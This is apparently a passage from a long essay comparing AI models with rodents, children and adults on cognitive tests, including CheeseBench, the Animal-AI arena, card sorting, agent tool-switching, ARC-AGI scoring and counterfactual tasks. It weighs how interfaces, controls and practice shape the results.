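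Bugaud turned nine rodent experiments into text for CheeseBench. The table gives the success rate that Bugaud estimated for trained rodents on each one.

| Task | What the animal has to do | Rodent reference |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Swim to a platform hidden under the water | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the escape hole among decoys | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach the goal arm by the correct path | 80% |
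| T-maze | Choose the correct arm at a junction | 80% |
| Radial arm maze | Collect food from four of eight arms without repeat visits | 70% |
| Delayed non-match to sample | See one option, wait, then choose a different one | 80% |
| Operant chamber | Press the lever that brings a reward | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Change compartments at a signal, before a shock | 70% |
| Place preference | Spend more time in the chamber where rewards come | 75% |

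These average 78.9%. In the text versions, the model sees a small map with symbols for the walls, the floor and its own position. It can move forward, turn left, turn right or stay put, and it receives rewards and punishments as numbers. The prompt is the same for every task. It tells the model to collect as much reward as possible, but not what the task is or what earns a reward. It also gives general advice that rats don't receive, such as repeating actions that lead to rewards and keeping track of position.

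Bugaud tested 13 models, six with publicly available parameters ("open" models) and seven proprietary ones. The next table shows the average success rate for each proprietary model and the best open one.

| Model or comparison | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% |
| Rodent reference | 78.9% |
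| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best open model | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% |
| Random moves | 38.0% |

Random moves succeed surprisingly often, so a score of 68% is less impressive than it looks. Bugaud also tested a simple learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked. It scored 0% in all the spatial mazes, but 98% in the operant chamber and 100% in the shuttle box, so those two tasks don't require anything as complex as a language model.

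### The radial arm maze

The radial arm maze has eight arms leading out from a centre, and four of them contain food. The animal has to collect all the food without entering the same arm twice, so it must remember where it has been. Rats learn to avoid repeat visits within several sessions.

A language model doing the text version plans up to eight moves at a time. It might turn towards an arm, walk to the end, receive a reward and come back to the centre. It then has to pick another arm, and the map does not show which ones it has tried. The model can see only its five most recent observations and the actions that followed them. On a longer trial it has to rely on its 500 characters of notes, which it can rewrite each time it plans more moves. A useful note would list the arms it has visited.

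The best open model succeeded in 10% of trials, and the largest Qwen model never did. With the same prompt and space for notes, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time and Claude Opus 4.6 in 90% of trials. Bugaud reasonably concludes that neither the interface nor a basic limit of this kind of network explains the open models' failure. GPT-4.1 scored 0%, but it mostly stayed put, so its score is weak evidence about its memory.

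### Weaknesses in the rodent comparison

No rodent did these exact tasks. Bugaud estimated the reference values from published learning curves, which often recorded something other than success, such as how far an animal swam, so Bugaud had to decide what would count as success and estimate how often trained animals would achieve it. The shuttle-box figure of 70% comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while inactive rats managed about 53%. Bugaud describes the values as order-of-magnitude reference points, so a difference of eight percentage points is not very meaningful.

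The rodents had also trained over several sessions, while each model had a single run, which favours the rodents. But the water maze was much easier for the models, because the map shows the "hidden" platform as a symbol. A program that looks for this symbol and takes the shortest route to it succeeds every time. The star maze also shows its goal, so a model can do well on both tasks by reading the map, without learning a location as a rat must.

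Most of the proprietary models had only ten trials per task in each of three displays: the map from above, a close-up view and a rough first-person view made of text characters. For each task, Bugaud counted only the display in which the model did best. The 86.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 therefore comes from 78 successes in 90 trials, and it needed 71 to match the rodent reference.

Choosing the best of three results raises a score even if the display makes no difference. If a model has a 70% chance of success in every display, its best result will average about 82% with ten trials per display and about 75% with 50, the typical number for the open models. The scoring method therefore probably raises the proprietary models' scores more. Bugaud reports that counting only the overhead map lowers each model's score by roughly 5 to 15 points. That would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82%, a range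 that includes the rodent reference.

The interface also affects scores. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 20% when it had to plan 16 moves at a time, and 57% when it saw only its latest observation and action instead of the last five. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its score from 47% to 32%. Three runs with the standard settings gave 31%, 46% and 47%, so some of this variation comes from differences between runs. Bugaud concludes that CheeseBench measures a model together with its interface.

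In the shuttle box task, one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 95%, while most of the proprietary models scored 10 to 40%. Bugaud suggests that the newer models are more cautious about acting early and run out of time before they learn to avoid the punishment. If so, their low scores reflect caution rather than an inability to learn, much as a well-fed rat may ignore a food reward it has learned to get. Giving the models more time would test this.

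The best proprietary models clearly did better than the open ones, especially in the radial arm maze, and they learned most of the tasks from very little guidance. But the comparison with rodents is too rough to show whether these models are better.

### Children and AI agents in the same arena

Comparisons between AI systems and animals are fairer when both do the same task. The Animal-AI environment is a simulated three-dimensional arena where a player collects green and yellow balls and avoids red ones. Researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks to recreate experiments from animal psychology. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) reports that several thousand ready-made experiments are available.

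In 2019, developers entered AI agents in a competition based on this arena. They could train their agents with all the objects, but the organizers kept the test tasks secret. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of the agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks. Most of these agents had learned by trial and error through reinforcement learning.

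The children earned 61% of the possible points on average, and the agents earned 34%. The best agent earned 49%. Children and agents did about equally well on the two easiest levels, which involved going to visible food and choosing the better of several rewards. The children did significantly better on the other eight levels, which included making detours around walls, working out where food must be after finding other places empty, and finding food that had rolled out of sight. Both groups did poorly when they had to use an object as a tool.

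The agents were good at fetching food in a plain arena but did significantly worse on a similar task in which the researchers had changed the colours of the walls and floor. The colours were irrelevant to the task, so the agents had probably learned to rely on irrelevant details of the scene. Psychologists also change irrelevant details as a control when they test animals.

The conditions were still not equal. The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions and for playing in a web browser. They also watched a two-minute video and could practise as often as they liked, while the agents had trained extensively in the arena. Only 59 of the 107 children who provided any data finished all 40 tasks, and they may have been more capable or persistent than the rest. The researchers also excluded children and agents that failed more than half of the easiest tasks.

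Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to three language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models solved some of the tasks on the two easiest levels and very few on the harder levels. The children did better overall than the models, and no model beat the ten best competition agents on any level. Showing the models a worked example made no consistent difference.

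This is weak evidence that the models lacked physical common sense, because they had much worse controls than the children. The children could steer continuously, while a model had to write a short script, such as an instruction to turn 180 degrees, and then received a single picture after the turn. If the food was off to one side, the model could turn past it without seeing it. The models often lined up almost correctly and just missed the ball. They were also limited to 30 scripts per task and started each task with no memory of the previous ones, whereas the children could improve as they went. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks the difficulty of steering may have mattered more than the reasoning.

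*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak and Lee, 2023) directly compares AI agents with live animals. The researchers raised newborn chicks in controlled surroundings and trained AI agents in virtual copies of those surroundings. The agents developed a preference for a familiar object, much as a chick imprints on the first thing it sees. But almost all the chicks learned to recognize the object from new angles, while the agents tended to recognize it only from angles they had seen.

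*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that experimenters use imprinting to test whether chicks understand that a hidden object still exists. Imprinting gives a chick a reason to look for the object. An AI system has no such built-in attachment, so a researcher who copied the experiment without supplying a substitute might mistake a lack of motivation for a lack of understanding.

### Card sorting

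The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test has measured set-shifting in people since the 1940s. Each card shows one to four shapes in a single colour. The person matches each new card to one of four others and hears only whether the match was right. The correct rule may be colour, shape or number, and it changes without warning after ten correct matches in a row. Someone who keeps following the old rule makes perseverative errors. A few of these are unavoidable, because the person learns of the change only by getting a card wrong.

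Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave a 64-card version to three models and to 30 healthy adults aged 20 to 35. The models saw the cards as pictures or as written descriptions, and had to either answer at once or reason step by step first. Each model took the test ten times in each condition. The table shows the average number of rules they completed, out of a maximum of five.

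| | Pictures, immediate answer | Text, immediate answer | Pictures, with reasoning | Text, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |

People completed 4.7 on average. The models matched them with text and step-by-step reasoning, but almost completely failed when they did not reason. However, reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores on CheeseBench.

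Some of the trouble with pictures came from misreading them. GPT-4o almost always counted six cards when there were five, and it sometimes miscounted the shapes on a card. A model that misreads a card may respond as if the rule had changed when it hasn't. This is the kind of sensory problem Bitterman had in mind, and someone who had seen only the picture results might have blamed the errors on inflexibility.

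The models could have learned about this famous test from their training data. To check, Hao and colleagues invented a version about alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The results were very similar, so the models were not just repeating memorized answers about coloured cards. But the logic was the same in both versions, so the models may still have recognized the general form of the puzzle.

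The models also got a lot of help from the instructions, which limited the rule to colour, shape or number and ruled out combinations. When Hao and colleagues removed the sentence about combinations, Gemini's average fell from 4.8 to 2.6 and GPT-4o's from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude's fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. At least two of the models therefore relied on being told which rules to consider, although none needed to be told when the rule changed.

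### Tools that stop working

Many AI systems now work as agents that use software tools to carry out tasks. A tool may stop working partway through a task, and the agent then has to switch to another. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests this ability with a meeting-scheduling task. The agent has three groups of tools that do the same job. Only one group is reliable at any time, and the agent has to work out which one from its successes and failures.

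Group A works for the first 15 turns, and then B replaces it without warning. After turn 40, Ye splits each run into three versions. In one, A becomes reliable again. In another, the agent has to switch to C, which has never worked before. In the third, B stays reliable as a control. Ye splits each version the same way after turn 65, and the test ends at turn 90.

Ye ran the test 16 times with each of four models. The table gives results for turns 41 to 65. The first figure is the average share of tool-group calls that went to the reliable group, and the second is the share of turns in which the agent completed the task.

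| Model | Back to A | Stay with B (control) | Switch to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.5 | 82%, 99% | 40%, 100% | 17%, 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53%, 75% | 86%, 94% | 40%, 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74%, 74% | 70%, 80% | 23%, 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52%, 100% | 52%, 98% | 25%, 87% |

MiMo probably scored 82% in the first column because it had never stopped favouring A, a habit that became useful again, rather than because it was good at reversal learning. In the control, where B stayed reliable, it sent only 40% of its calls to B.

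GPT-5.5 instead kept calling other groups along with the reliable one, so only about half of its calls went to the right place, but it still completed nearly all its tasks when A or B was reliable. Whether that counts as inflexible depends on how much the extra calls matter. They would matter little for looking up a calendar, but could be expensive if each call cost money. All four models had the most trouble with C, the group that had never worked before.

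Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. Ye's overall score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, so one bad period lowers the whole score. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. Gemini's rose only from 0.25 to 0.32, and MiMo's barely changed, from 0.13 to 0.15.

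### Performance and competence

In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue that AI researchers should adopt the methods of animal psychology because both fields risk overlooking an ability that an animal or AI system has, or crediting it with one that it lacks.

Psychologists studying dogs mistook failure on a test for a lack of ability. In the test, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to look behind the screen, and early researchers concluded that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container distracts them, and several other tests suggest that they can track hidden objects. Voudouris and colleagues give a similar example from language models, which can make mistakes with large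 numbers because a single token may combine several digits. Models do much better at arithmetic when researchers reduce this problem.

The second mistake is best known from Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues his owner gave unconsciously. Image-recognition programs have a comparable weakness. They can identify objects very accurately but fail when pictures are changed in ways too small for a person to see, because they rely mostly on superficial features such as texture.

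Control tasks help avoid the second mistake. The recoloured arena, the alien card game and the branch in which B stayed reliable all tested whether a good score had another explanation. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) also recommends analysing the kinds of errors a system makes. For instance, GPT-4.1 mostly stayed still in the radial arm maze, which changes how its score of zero should be interpreted.

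Avoiding the first mistake requires distinguishing competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what a system does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the question. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites work by Hu and Frank showing that extra demands in a task can hide a model's abilities. Having to steer by script in the Animal-AI arena was probably such a demand.

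Matching test conditions reduces the problem. People in experiments often get instructions and practice, while models get neither. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Lampinen's 2024 work on this imbalance. Researchers cannot match conditions perfectly when one participant uses a keyboard and the other writes scripts, but they can at least give both the same information, the same chance to practise and enough time to respond.

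*Just aware enough* (2026) cites a definition by Harding and Sharadin meant to make competence testable. A model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under suitable conditions when it "tries", and if its success is not a coincidence. The difficulty is deciding which conditions are suitable. If a researcher can keep changing them after every failure, no result will count against an ability. Critics can raise the same objection to Macphail's hypothesis.

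The pigeon experiments suggest limiting such excuses by naming the condition that might be hiding an ability, changing it and testing again. Ye did this for agents by adding an instruction that supplied a strategy. With that strategy, GPT-5.5 could evidently stay with a reliable tool, but the result does not show that it would have found the strategy alone. MiMo and Gemini improved very little with the same help. They may lack the ability or need a different kind of help, and further tests would be needed to find out which.

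## Tests on unfamiliar problems, with people as the reference

In the card-sorting and tool-switching tests, the right choice changes without warning but always comes from a short list, such as colour, shape or number. Chollet's puzzles are less predictable because each has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. He published the first set in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a practical counterpart to his formula for intelligence. Researchers now call that set ARC-AGI-1, and harder versions followed in 2025 and 2026. The best AI models failed almost completely on each new version at first but later reached near-perfect scores, and it is unclear how much of this rise reflects greater flexibility.

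### Grid puzzles

An ARC puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, which can have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one puzzle in which the solver must cut out a framed part of the grid, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into the hole that matches it.

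The puzzles require only basic knowledge of objects, goals, numbers and geometry, which Chollet wanted the people and AI systems being compared to share. They require no language or facts about the world. Every puzzle is supposed to be unique, so memorized answers should not help.

The first version of ARC was easier to solve by brute force than Chollet had intended. In a 2020 competition, the best entry solved only about 20% of the hidden puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by searching through combinations of simple operations. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers therefore wrote puzzles that combine several rules, or in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

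The designers also tested candidate puzzles on 407 people in supervised sessions. Participants' results had no clear relationship to their occupation or their experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles. Each puzzle in the final test sets had been solved by at least two people, which is what the designers mean when they say humans can solve all of them. A typical person can't solve them all. People succeeded on 66% of the test grids they attempted, so a model that scores above 90% is probably doing better than most of the participants.

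### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces the puzzles with simple video games. They are played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, using up to five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. In one maze-like game, the player has to discover how to deal with guards and moving patrols. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

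The score depends on how many moves a player needs as well as on whether it succeeds. For each completed level,

level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)²

where *a* is the number of moves the AI made and *h* is the human baseline. A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. The foundation limits the credit for beating the baseline, so that one lucky shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere.

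Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels and never completes the fourth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15, or 40%. If it had used twice as many moves on the third level, the score would be 25%.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games. The testers got no instructions and played each game only once. Ten people tried each game, and the designers used it only if at least two of the testers completed every level. To set the baseline, the foundation ranks the people who completed a level by number of moves and picks the one in the middle. People who gave up don't affect the baseline, so it describes a successful player rather than an average one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*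 (2026) estimates from the foundation's game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

The choice of problems also favours people. When too few testers could complete a game, the foundation sent it back to its designer, and the ARC puzzles have always followed the guideline "easy for humans, hard for AI". This is a sensible way to find abilities that AI lacks. But a low AI score doesn't show that people are better at unfamiliar problems in general, because the designers removed problems that people couldn't solve.

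### The record so far

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and Chollet and colleagues warned that scores below 5% were probably noise. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Scores improved almost as much in ARC Prize's own competition, where entries must run offline on limited hardware. The winning score there rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% a year later (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

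Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes the history when it gets too long.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
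| Summer 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The score for GPT-5.5 comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the score for Claude Opus 5 comes from The Decoder. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's standard score as 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, while Faisal gives it as 81.2%. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's list, which doesn't name a setup. It is presumably an adapted score, since it is far above the other two.

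### Setup and computation

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score because the same model had finished commercial video games such as *Pokémon FireRed*. The test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings used in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarize long histories. On the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

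Chollet told The Decoder that such settings are fair if they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and any customer can use them, though he acknowledged that they make it harder to compare models from different companies. This seems right, because the adapted setup is arguably closer to the human conditions than the standard one. A person playing the game also remembers why they made their last move.

Researchers at Duke University designed a setup for particular games after seeing a few of the public ones. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Some of the skill in the successful case evidently came from the designers.

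Better memory therefore explains much of the gap between the last two columns of the table. But most of the rise in the standard column, from under 1% to more than 70% in eight months, must have come from better models, because the setup there stayed minimal.

More computation can also raise scores. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet and colleagues put the cost of the two runs at about $200 and $20,000 per puzzle. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

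ARC-AGI-3 counts moves but not thinking time. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing credit. People can also pause to think, but the foundation asked them to finish within about 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that extra thinking helped mainly when the model had trouble remembering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores in the standard setup of 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. The model scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, which is hard to explain. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% regardless of effort.

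People are still much cheaper, so whether the model or the person is more efficient depends on whether efficiency is measured in moves or money. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Practice or greater flexibility

A developer can prepare a model for ARC without knowing the hidden puzzles. It can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its best evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3, which received a puzzle as grids of numbers and, in its reasoning, called 3 green and 6 magenta. This is the standard ARC colour code,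 but the prompt didn't mention ARC or colours.

That proves familiarity with the format, but not practice on millions of puzzles. Stronger evidence comes from Faisal, who reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 34 megabytes, so it can't have had much general knowledge. Specialized training can apparently improve performance on these puzzles a great deal.

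High scores on the puzzles also don't guarantee high scores on the games. In ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three tests. A poor memory setup may have held both models back in the games, but a tripling like the one OpenAI achieved would still leave them below 20%. If the puzzle scores reflected a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, one would expect higher scores on the games.

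Practice is a weaker explanation for the top ARC-AGI-3 scores. The foundation published only 25 games and designed the hidden ones to be different. Developers could still have created their own games for training, and outsiders can't rule this out because developers don't publish their training data. But even a model that has practised on thousands of games has to learn the rules of a new one while playing it.

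In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves on average. It kept notes on the state of each game in its own shorthand. For one game with adjustable parts, it wrote a plan to extend one part to length 3, retract another to length 2 and then shorten the first to 1. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it learned to finish the games, and concedes that it was wrong.

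*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that shows how this kind of learning works. It uses an openly available model whose parameters are not trained on the test games. Each agent makes a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files it can consult later. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes the result to many separate choices, including, for some entries, reinforcement learning on the system's earlier attempts, so practice and learning during the game both contributed.

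It is less clear how far the ability extends. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive but says the key question is how robustly it can build such models of a game. He expects it to do best where a computer can check the answer. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that a model may need as few moves as a person without having formed the same concepts. ARC Prize says the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not regard a perfect score as proof of artificial general intelligence.

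On balance, the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is good evidence that the leading models have become more flexible, at least in small worlds with consistent rules. The rise on ARC-AGI-2 is weaker evidence, because practice could account for more of it. The earliest scores on any such test are probably the most informative, because developers have not yet had time to prepare. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

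### Familiar problems with changed rules

Researchers can also take a problem that models solve easily and change one of its assumptions. In ordinary arithmetic, 25 + 37 is 62. In base nine, which carries at nine instead of ten, it is 63. Adjusting to the new base requires understanding addition, not just remembering sums.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made changes like this to 11 kinds of task. Their versions included addition in other bases, a programming language that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and other models of the time usually did better than chance on the altered tasks but much worse than on the originals. They seemed to have learned methods that were partly general but worked best under the usual assumptions. Most people would also make more mistakes in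 base nine, at least at first, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that a model was reciting.

A longer dispute concerned analogies between strings of letters. If *abcd* changes to *abce*, what should *ijkl* change to? The usual answer is *ijkm*. Webb, Holyoak and Lu found in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023) that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on problems like these. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) then gave people and GPT models the same kind of problem with a shuffled alphabet. If the alphabet begins *x, l, k, w, b* and *xlk* changes to *xlw*, then *lkw* should change to *lkb*. People still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply.

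Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in 2024 that the models' difficulty was in counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet. When they let GPT-4 write and run computer code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did. The task demand had hidden an ability, but the successful system was a model with a tool, while the people had only the printed alphabet.

Small changes to school arithmetic word problems caused similar failures. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, added irrelevant remarks to the problems. For example, a problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

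All of these models are now far out of date. A model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game would probably cope with a shuffled alphabet, so the old failures are weak evidence about the current leading models. Even the best models are still inconsistent, however. Kelly and colleagues found in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) that they sometimes fail on close variants of easy questions.

### Children and the missing tool

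In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tested the flexible use of ordinary objects. They asked 42 children aged 3 to 7 and 30 adults to solve everyday problems without the usual tool. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, and the choices were a ruler, a teapot and a stove. People associate a ruler with a compass, but it doesn't help here. The right answer is the teapot, because it has a round bottom that can be traced.

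The researchers gave five language models the same problems as text. They also asked both the people and the models which objects went best together, a question that requires only familiar associations.

| | Which objects go together | Which object solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 84% | 95% |
| Language models | 59% to 83% | 8% to 75% |

The best model came close to people on associations but was ten percentage points behind the children at finding a new use for an object. Random guessing among three objects would be right a third of the time, so the model that scored 8% must have systematically chosen a wrong answer, perhaps the familiar tool. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik take the results to support their view that language models are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people already know.

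The evidence for that broad conclusion is fairly thin. The samples were small, the models' scores varied very widely, and the best model was not far behind a group of young children. The models also date from 2023. Repeating the test with current models would not settle the question, because the teapot example has appeared in news articles and may well be in their training data. A fair repeat would need new objects and problems, with children and models tested at the same time.

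The children also had an advantage that the scores don't reflect. Most of them had presumably seen and handled round objects, and perhaps traced around a cup, while the models had only processed text about such things.

### How much experience each learner needed

Children learn a language from far fewer words than a model does. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text that a child might encounter, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13. The 8-billion-parameter model in the section on storage was trained on roughly 11 trillion words, at least 110,000 times as many. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) similarly puts the difference at four or five orders of magnitude. It suggests that children may make up for the difference with knowledge they have before they learn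 to speak, information from their other senses, and conversation with other people.

Part of the difference comes from what the models are supposed to learn. The winning model in the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, was trained on at most 100 million words, yet on tests largely about grammar it outperformed some models trained on trillions. Learning grammar seems to require much less text than learning facts. A 13-year-old also knows very little about most of the subjects a large model can discuss, so the ratio of their word counts exaggerates how much less efficient the model is.

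The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects to counting only words. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second to the brain, which comes to about 115 terabytes. At about six bytes a word, the 11 trillion words used to train the 8-billion-parameter model come to about 66 terabytes, far more than the 7 terabytes that Morris and colleagues give. On this count, the child has received a little less than twice as much data as the model.

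But most of what the eyes send to the brain is repetitive, since one moment looks much like the next, and children who are born blind still learn to speak and reason. Raw bytes are therefore a poor measure of useful experience. Visual input is still a valid objection to the claim that a child learns about the world from 100 million words alone.

Evolution's contribution to ability is harder to measure. Zador (2019), in *A Critique of Pure Learning*, argues that animals are born with much of their ability, and that training an artificial network corresponds partly to evolution and only partly to learning during a lifetime. If so, comparing a model's whole training with one childhood is biased against the model, because it leaves out what the child inherited.

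Evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. A human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, so it can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the model's training text, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. But the genome's size is a poor measure of how much trial and error produced it. A short set of instructions can result from a very long search, and natural selection tested variations in countless animals over hundreds of millions of years.

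If we count evolution for people, we must also decide what to count for the model. People with evolved brains wrote its training text and designed its network and training method. The model therefore benefits from some results of human evolution and culture without repeating the processes that produced them.

The purpose of the comparison determines what to count. Someone who wants to know how quickly a child and a model will learn a new game can ignore how each got its starting abilities and count only the moves, as ARC-AGI-3 does. Answering Chollet's stricter question, how well a learner turns limited knowledge and experience into skill, requires counting those starting abilities too. ARC-AGI-3 scores don't adjust for them, though the adults who set the baseline had decades of experience with objects, many had probably played video games, and the models had read much of the internet.

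## Test batteries and what their scores measure

ARC's designers tried to keep stored knowledge out of their puzzles. Other researchers test both knowledge and flexibility with a battery, a set of different tests whose results they report side by side or add up. The total depends heavily on how they weight each test, and a test's name does not always accurately describe the ability a model needs to pass it.

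### An IQ score for search engines

In *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model*, Liu and Shi (2015) made an early attempt to place people and machines on one scale. They calculated an "AI IQ" from four abilities, which they weighted by pooling expert opinion.

| Ability | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring knowledge | 10% | Recognizing a spoken sum |
| Mastering knowledge | 15% | Naming the longest river in the world |
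| Creating knowledge | 65% | Writing a short story around four given keywords |
| Passing on knowledge | 10% | Drawing a rectangle on request |

In 2014 Liu and Shi put 60 questions to 50 search engines and three people. The 18-year-old scored 97 out of 100, the 12-year-old 84.5 and the 6-year-old 55.5. Google came first among the search engines with 26.5, followed by the Chinese engine Baidu with 23.5. They concluded that the engines had caught up with people or passed them at mastering knowledge, but had almost no ability to create it.

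The weights largely determined this ranking. An engine that creates nothing cannot score above 35, however much knowledge it stores. The 19 engines at the bottom of the list each scored 6. A system gets three points for accepting typed words and three for returning them, so these engines presumably earned all their points that way.

*Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) reports that Google's score had reached 47.28 by 2016. If the weights had not changed, at least 12 of those points came from questions about creating knowledge. The human scores used for comparison were still those of the three people from 2014. The scale is now mainly of historical interest, but later batteries have the same problems with weights and human reference groups.

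### Ten abilities from human psychology

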